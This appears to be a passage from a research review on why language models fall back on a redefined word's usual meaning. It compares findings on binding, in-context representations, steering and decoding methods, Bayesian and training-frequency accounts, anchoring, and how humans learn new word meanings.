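When a prompt defines several words, the model also has to track which meaning belongs to which word. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this problem with names and attributes. To use an invented example, if a text places Ann in Paris and Bob in Rome, the model has to connect each person with the right city. They found that models add a matching pair of vectors (lists of numbers), called binding IDs, to the token states of the name and its attribute. Models could reliably tell apart very different binding IDs but confused similar ones.

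*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a later study of nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, found that models rely only partly on the order in which the pairs appear. Order works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models depend more on two other mechanisms. One of these uses the words themselves to find the right partner. Entries in the middle of a long glossary may be more error-prone for the same reason.

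A failure of binding would explain how a model can represent both words of a definition without connecting them. But a name like Ann has no strong link to any city before the prompt supplies one, whereas "doctor" is already linked to "hospital". A test of binding for redefined words would have to include competition between the old link and the new one.

### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a long prompt can change how a model represents familiar words. They placed common words with unrelated meanings, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a grid. The prompt contained only a long random walk on the grid, a sequence in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the walk.

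To measure the effect, the researchers averaged each word's recent states in a given layer and calculated a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

Energy = sum, over all neighbouring pairs, of (distance between their states)²

The energy is lower when neighbours on the grid have similar states. It fell as the walk got longer, and shortly after it reached its lowest point, the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. By then, a two-dimensional plot of the states looked like the grid. The usual meanings were still visible in early layers. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, as the prompt required.

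The usual meaning was harder to displace when the words already had an order. Language models tend to represent the days of the week as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different ring and looked at the directions in which the model's internal states for the days varied most. The calendar ring still occupied the first two directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model still learned to predict the new order well. It therefore seems to keep the usual meaning even when it answers correctly, though the study did not measure whether the calendar ring made correct answers less probable.

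Some of this rearrangement may occur simply because attention heads often carry information from one token to the next. Each word in the walk follows one of its neighbours on the grid, so this alone would make neighbours' representations more alike, without the words having anything like a new meaning.

### Whether models can use the new arrangement

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They first compared two prompts containing the same kind of walk. In one, the walk was part of the model's own answer, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the user supplied the walk and asked for the next word. The internal arrangement was about equally good in both, but the models were reliable only when they could continue the walk directly.

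In a second test, the model saw the walk, then examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", and had to apply the rule to another word. The best results were around 40%, on a four-by-four grid. For rules that move only one place, picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 33%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule but could not apply it to a layout they had only inferred. Lepori and colleagues call the new representations "largely inert". The words' states also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than during the walk.

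The researchers also tested four reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. These did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models solved nearly every problem when given explicit coordinates. All four models date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

The results suggest one reason stated definitions work better than examples. A statement gives the model words it can look back at, while an arrangement inferred from examples may fade as soon as the task changes. The results also show that finding a new meaning in a model's internal states does not prove that the model can use it.

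### Shifting answers toward the prompt

Steering methods change a model's activations while it runs and leave its weights alone. These are the main results from the studies of facts. The percentages are the share of answers in the intended direction, and they are not directly comparable because the prompts differ:

| Study and model | Change | Intended answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
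| Yu and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B | Reverse one memory head | In the prompt | 26% | 86.2% |
| Jin and colleagues, average of eight models | Remove memory heads | In the prompt | 50.3% | 88.8% |
| Jin and colleagues, average of eight models | Remove in-context heads | Stored fact | 49.7% | 93.7% |
| Ortu and colleagues, GPT-2 | Boost two heads | Stored fact | 4% | 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | Boost three heads | Stored fact | 30% | 50% |
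| Dotsinski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Boost two heads | Stored fact | 15% | 22% |

Only the first two rows are attempts to make a model follow the prompt. Both gains are large, but they come from questions about capital cities and from models released by 2023. Jin and colleagues report that their method also works for other relations, such as a country's official language. However, the number of heads it removes had to be tuned for each dataset in *CUB* (2025), a comparison of methods for making models use their context.

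Decoding methods don't touch the network's internal values. They change the logits before the program picks a token. One of them, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the extra information and exaggerates the difference:

Adjusted logit = (1 + w) × logit with the definition − w × logit without it

If "forest" leads "hospital" by 3 nats with the glossary and trails it by 6 nats without the glossary (invented figures), a w of 0.5 gives an adjusted lead of 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6, or 7.5 nats. The method seems well suited to redefined words because it subtracts the preference that causes the interference. In Wang's regression, each nat of that preference lowered the target by only 0.114 nats, so a w of about 0.13 would cancel this effect on average. A much larger w could distort the rest of the text, and the method runs the model twice for every token. Nobody seems to have published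 a test of it on redefined words.

Wang's three-position patch works on redefined words, but it isn't a practical remedy. It requires a second prompt in which a bland word replaces the familiar one, and anyone who can write that prompt could use the bland word in the original document. Symbol tuning doesn't need a second prompt, but it requires further training to change the model's weights.

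## What causes the conflict: the proposed explanations compared

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a word's usual meaning survives a redefinition. Some of these can be true together, since one may explain why the usual meaning is strong and another how it gets into the answer. But they differ on what should help:

| Proposed cause | What should help the model follow the new meaning |
|---|---|
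| The model weighs the definition as evidence against a prior | Stronger evidence for the new meaning, or a weaker prior |
| Training text nearly always uses words in their usual meanings | Further training on text that breaks with usual meanings |
| The model finds the definition but doesn't tie it to the word | Placing the definition next to the question |
| A hard task brings up a memorised routine with its usual values | An easier task, or one without a familiar routine |
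| The prompt leaves the scope of the new meaning unclear | Stating exactly where the new meaning applies |

### Weighing the definition as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. With two possible answers, it is simplest in logarithms:

Log-odds after the definition = log-odds before it + evidence from the definition

Suppose a model favours "hospital" over "forest" by 6 nats before it processes the glossary, and the glossary supplies 9 nats of evidence for "forest" (these figures are invented). "Forest" then leads by 3 nats, or about 20 to 1. If the model had favoured "hospital" by 7 nats, "forest" would lead by only 2 nats, or about 7 to 1. The model answers correctly both times, but the extra nat of prior preference reduces the lead by one nat.

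Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, made the theoretical case that language models do something like this. They considered prompts made of examples, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept that shapes the whole text. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept, and it does the same with a prompt:

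P(answer given prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer given concept and prompt) × P(concept given prompt)

As the examples accumulate, nearly all the probability goes to one concept, and the model answers as if it had learned the task. Xie and colleagues proved this for artificial text generated by hidden Markov models, simple processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. Small networks trained on such text learned from examples in a prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text.

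The proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt could also have been behind the training text. The examples must also provide more information about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format obscures. Reversed film-review labels may not meet the first condition, which could be why accuracy levelled off in the experiments by Kossen, Gal and Rainforth however many examples they added. The theory covers prompts that give examples, and Xie and colleagues did not extend it to stated definitions such as those in a glossary.

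A related theory deals with people, who often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, assumed that changing a belief takes computation, at a cost λ for each unit of change. The best new belief then minimises this sum:

Distance from the Bayesian answer + λ × distance from the old belief

For two possible answers, the solution is:

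New log-odds = evidence / (1 + λ) + old log-odds

If λ is 0, this is Bayes' rule. If λ is 1, the evidence gets half weight and the prior gets full weight. The glossary's 9 nats of evidence then shrink to 4.5, and "hospital" is favoured by 1.5 nats. Zhu and colleagues compared the rule with experiments in which people guess which of two bags a series of coloured chips came from. On average, people gave the evidence a weight of 0.47 and the prior a weight of 0.90, close to the 0.5 and 1 that the rule gives when λ is 1.

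Zhu and Griffiths developed the theory further in a journal article, also called *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025). Wang cites it as an example of a policy that suits uncertain evidence but not definitions. Wang did not estimate these weights for language models.

### One nat or a tenth of a nat

In Wang's regression, an extra nat of prior preference lowered the target's score by only about 0.1 nats. Taken at face value, this rules out the additive formula. Adding a limit on computation doesn't change this, because λ weakens the evidence and leaves the prior at full weight. Wang's measure also subtracts one score from the other, so if the glossary supplies as much evidence about "doctor" as about the neutral word "class", the evidence cancels out, whatever its weight.

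But the subtraction removes part of the prior too. Some of the preference for "hospital" may have nothing to do with doctors, for example if "hospital" is the more likely word in most sentences. Say the preference is 6 nats after "doctor" and 4 nats after "class". The formula then predicts 2 nats of interference. Wang measured the preference only after the familiar word, so the regression compares those 2 nats with the full 6. If the part of the preference unrelated to the familiar word varies a lot from item to item, the slope will be well below one even if the formula is exactly right.

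The general part probably does not explain the whole gap. If the two parts are independent, the general part's variance would have to be nearly eight times that of the part due to the familiar word to lower the slope to 0.114 on its own. The regression also adjusts for word frequency and number of tokens, which should already remove some of the general part. Measuring the preference after the neutral words as well would show whether the general part explains the whole gap.

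The sum over concepts in Xie and colleagues' theory leads to a different prediction from the additive formula. Imagine that a model gives 99% probability to the reading on which the glossary applies and 1% to the reading on which "doctor" keeps its usual meaning:

| Answer | If the glossary applies | If the usual meaning applies | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "forest" | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.594 |
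| "hospital" | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.0011 |

"Forest" leads "hospital" by 6.3 nats. If "forest" became a thousand times less likely under the usual meaning, the prior preference for "hospital" would grow by 6.9 nats, but the lead would barely change, because almost none of the probability of "forest" comes from that meaning. If "hospital" instead became twice as likely under the usual meaning, the preference would grow by only 0.7 nats, but the lead would shrink by nearly as much.

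A model that averages over two readings could easily produce a low slope if prior preferences differ mostly in how unlikely the target is. So Wang's slope is evidence against simple addition, but not against Bayesian accounts in general. A regression with separate terms for the prior probabilities of the target and the distractor would be a better test.

### Certainty and irrelevant numbers

The strength of a prior also matters when a prompt contains something the model should ignore. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just come across, even an arbitrary one, and so do those of language models. Psychologists call this anchoring. (It is almost the reverse of an anchored response to a redefined constant, where the model sticks to its old answer.)

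Owusu and Feldman found in 2026 that a model's resistance to irrelevant numbers depends on its confidence, not its accuracy. Models could resist an irrelevant number when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) summarise this result in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* and study the effect inside four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used 100 estimation questions with nine answer options each. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that included one of the wrong answers. A control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs.

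The number reduced the right answer's lead over the matching wrong one in every model. These are the average losses, in nats:

| Model | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 1.28 | 2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 3.69 | 7.10 |

The models answered with a letter, so they were not just copying the number. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would answer just as well here, because a slot machine provides no evidence about the question. These models evidently respond to information in the prompt even when it is irrelevant, which is a problem for any explanation that assumes they weigh evidence correctly.

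The results for certainty fit Wang's finding that stronger priors interfere more. A strong prior helps a model ignore an irrelevant number in the prompt, but it also makes the model less likely to follow a glossary. Making a model more or less certain would therefore improve one kind of answer and worsen the other. To do well at both, the model has to recognize which parts of the prompt are definitions to follow and which are irrelevant.

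Owusu and colleagues also traced the effect to connections mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. If redefinitions work similarly, a location found in one family of models may be of little use in another.

### Training on ordinary usage

On this account, a model uses the usual meaning because doing so almost always lowered its prediction error in pretraining. McKenzie and colleagues hold a version of this view and classify the test with the redefined π as a "strong prior" task.

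Two other tests in that group involve no new meanings. In Memo Trap, the model has to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Most series of models got worse at this as they got larger, and GPT-4 chose the famous ending more often than chance. In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models corrected it more often. Models may therefore sometimes appear to keep a word's usual meaning when they are just completing a familiar string, such as "The first digit of π is 3".

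The best support for this explanation comes from symbol tuning, in which a few thousand steps of training on arbitrary labels made Flan-PaLM much more likely to follow reversed labels, while more of the usual instruction tuning did not. In Resisting Correction, performance even declined more steeply with size in two series of models trained to be helpful or to give highly rated answers, which McKenzie and colleagues found surprising. Training models to follow instructions is apparently not enough if those instructions rarely conflict with ordinary usage.

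A weakness of this account is that training text also contains many local definitions. Contracts, mathematics papers and programs all assign meanings to words and symbols, and a model that didn't use them would predict the rest of the text badly. The account therefore has to assume that definitions that contradict usual meanings are rare, and nobody seems to have counted those in a training set. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, adding many such definitions to the training text of one. Without such a test, it is easy to fit the account to almost any failure after the fact.

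The account is also compatible with the Bayesian one. Training frequency could determine how strong the prior is, and the model could then combine that prior with the prompt using something like Bayes' rule.

### Finding the definition without applying it

The tests of finding and using a definition suggest that models don't revise a single belief about a word, since such a revision should carry over to every question about that word. DeepSeek V4 Pro misread some idioms even though it could identify the passage they depended on. Models in the programming tests by Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues recognised the new rule for "+" but still treated it as addition.

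The model may fail at binding, which Wang describes as keeping the new meaning attached to a familiar word while the word's old associate is still a plausible answer. Wang's patching results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

Failure to link a word to its new definition cannot be the whole cause, because models link other words to the same definitions quite well. In the doctor example, Gemma gave "forest" a lead of more than 16 nats when the glossary defined "class". Most models in the programming tests also did much better with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar ones whose meanings had been swapped. The difficulty seems to arise mainly when the word already has another meaning, so this explanation still has to assume a strong prior for that meaning.

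Unlike the training account, the Bayesian account predicts that moving or repeating the definition should help even if the prior stays the same. The translation tests by Wu, Court and Elsner support this only for some positions. Adding a copy of the definition after the sentence to be translated increased use of the new meaning, but adding extra copies before it did not. A Bayesian reasoner that treated every copy as new evidence would have used the new meaning more in both cases.

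### Memorised routines

A person who has often calculated the area of a circle may write 3.14 before remembering that the exercise gave π another value. A model could make the same mistake if a hard problem leads it to retrieve a formula or procedure along with its usual values.

McKenzie and colleagues describe other tests in which larger models seem to do an easier task instead of the one they were given. In one, the model has to round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits. The right answer is 94000, but some larger models consistently chose 93786.33, which has two decimal places. In another, larger models chose "dog" to complete the sentence "A beagle is not a type of".

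This account predicts that when a constant is redefined, models will give more anchored responses on harder questions, even though the definition stays the same. The largest Llama model showed that pattern with absurd values, but many of the hard questions never mentioned the constant. Llama-3.3's results are better evidence, because step-by-step reasoning helped it with normal programs but not with programs whose operators were exchanged.

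Wang's prompts, however, such as "A word related to 'doctor'", involve no calculation or formula, and the usual meaning still interfered. Memorised routines could add to the problem in physics and programming, but they can't explain it in general. Researchers could measure how much these routines contribute by giving models the same new value of π in two problems with the same number of steps, only one of which follows a textbook formula.

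### Prompts with more than one fair reading

When a prompt does not specify where a new meaning applies, a model that keeps the usual meaning may have read the prompt correctly. For example, giving "π" a new value does not change the size of the Earth, and defining "letter" as "mouse" does not forbid writing "mouse".

The ambiguity explanation is more a criticism of the tests than a theory of how models work, and it applies to some tests much better than to others. On the test with the redefined π, the people who checked a sample of questions always agreed with the answer key. This check is limited, because a person choosing between 4 and 3 can easily guess which answer the test's author wants. Still, it makes ambiguity an unlikely reason for the low scores of the large models of 2022.

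Wording affects the results as this account predicts. When Wu, Court and Elsner weakened "means" to "may mean", their models relied more on the rest of the sentence. But clear wording does not always help. The programming tests defined "+" unambiguously, and several models still got almost every program with swapped operators wrong. Wang's glossary prompt is similarly explicit, telling the model to use only the glossary. Ambiguity therefore explains some individual answers, and researchers have to rule it out before they look for a cause inside the model.

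### How people learn new meanings for familiar words

People also have to learn new meanings for old words, as they did when "mouse" and "cloud" became computer terms. In experiments that Rodd and colleagues published in 2012, adults read short texts that gave familiar words invented meanings. The adults recalled a new meaning better when it was related to the old one.

Maciejewski, Rodd and colleagues (2020), in *The cost of learning new meanings for familiar words*, used the same texts to test what happens to a word's old meaning. In one text, a "sip" is a small amount of hacked computer data. The researchers created unrelated meanings by swapping texts between words. After four days of training, people took longer to decide about pairs such as "sip" and "liquid", which require the old meaning. The delay was smaller when the new meaning was related to the old one, and words without a new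 meaning showed no delay. *Semantic Similarity to Known Second Language Words Impacts Learning of New Meanings* reports a similar advantage for related meanings among people learning a second language, and the advantage was larger a week later.

Language models resemble people in this respect. In Patel and colleagues' database questions, models tended to do best with words that suited the new meaning. In Wang's experiment, interference was weaker for technical terms and double meanings than for arbitrary redefinitions. The reason may be the same in people and models. Maciejewski and colleagues discuss theories in which a word's meaning is a pattern of many features, and related meanings compete less because they share some of them. Language models also represent words as patterns of many numbers, but nobody seems to have tested whether shared features explain Wang's results.

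The likeness is weaker for strong priors. Fang and Perfetti (2018), in *Learning new meanings for known words*, taught 30 students unrelated meanings for common and rare words, such as "causing war" for "plenty". Over the following week, the students retained the new meanings of the common words better than those of the rare words. An earlier paper with the same main title found that, during learning itself, familiarity with a word helped at first, but interference from its old meaning became more important later. This does not contradict Wang, because how common a word is differs from how strongly it suggests one particular answer. But it shows that knowing a word well can help people learn a new meaning for it, even an unrelated one.

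People may also need to hold back the old meaning. In *The Inhibitory Mechanism in Learning Ambiguous Words in a Second Language*, learners with better inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an unwanted response, did better on a word's second meaning. In Wang's patching experiment on language models, however, lowering the usual answer was not enough.

The largest difference is that the people in these experiments formed lasting memories over repeated trials or several days, whereas a glossary leaves a model's weights unchanged and has no effect on the next conversation. Maciejewski and colleagues also measured how the new meaning affects the old one, the reverse of interference in Wang's sense. A closer human comparison would have people read a single glossary line and answer at once, with "doctor" in some lines and "class" in others.
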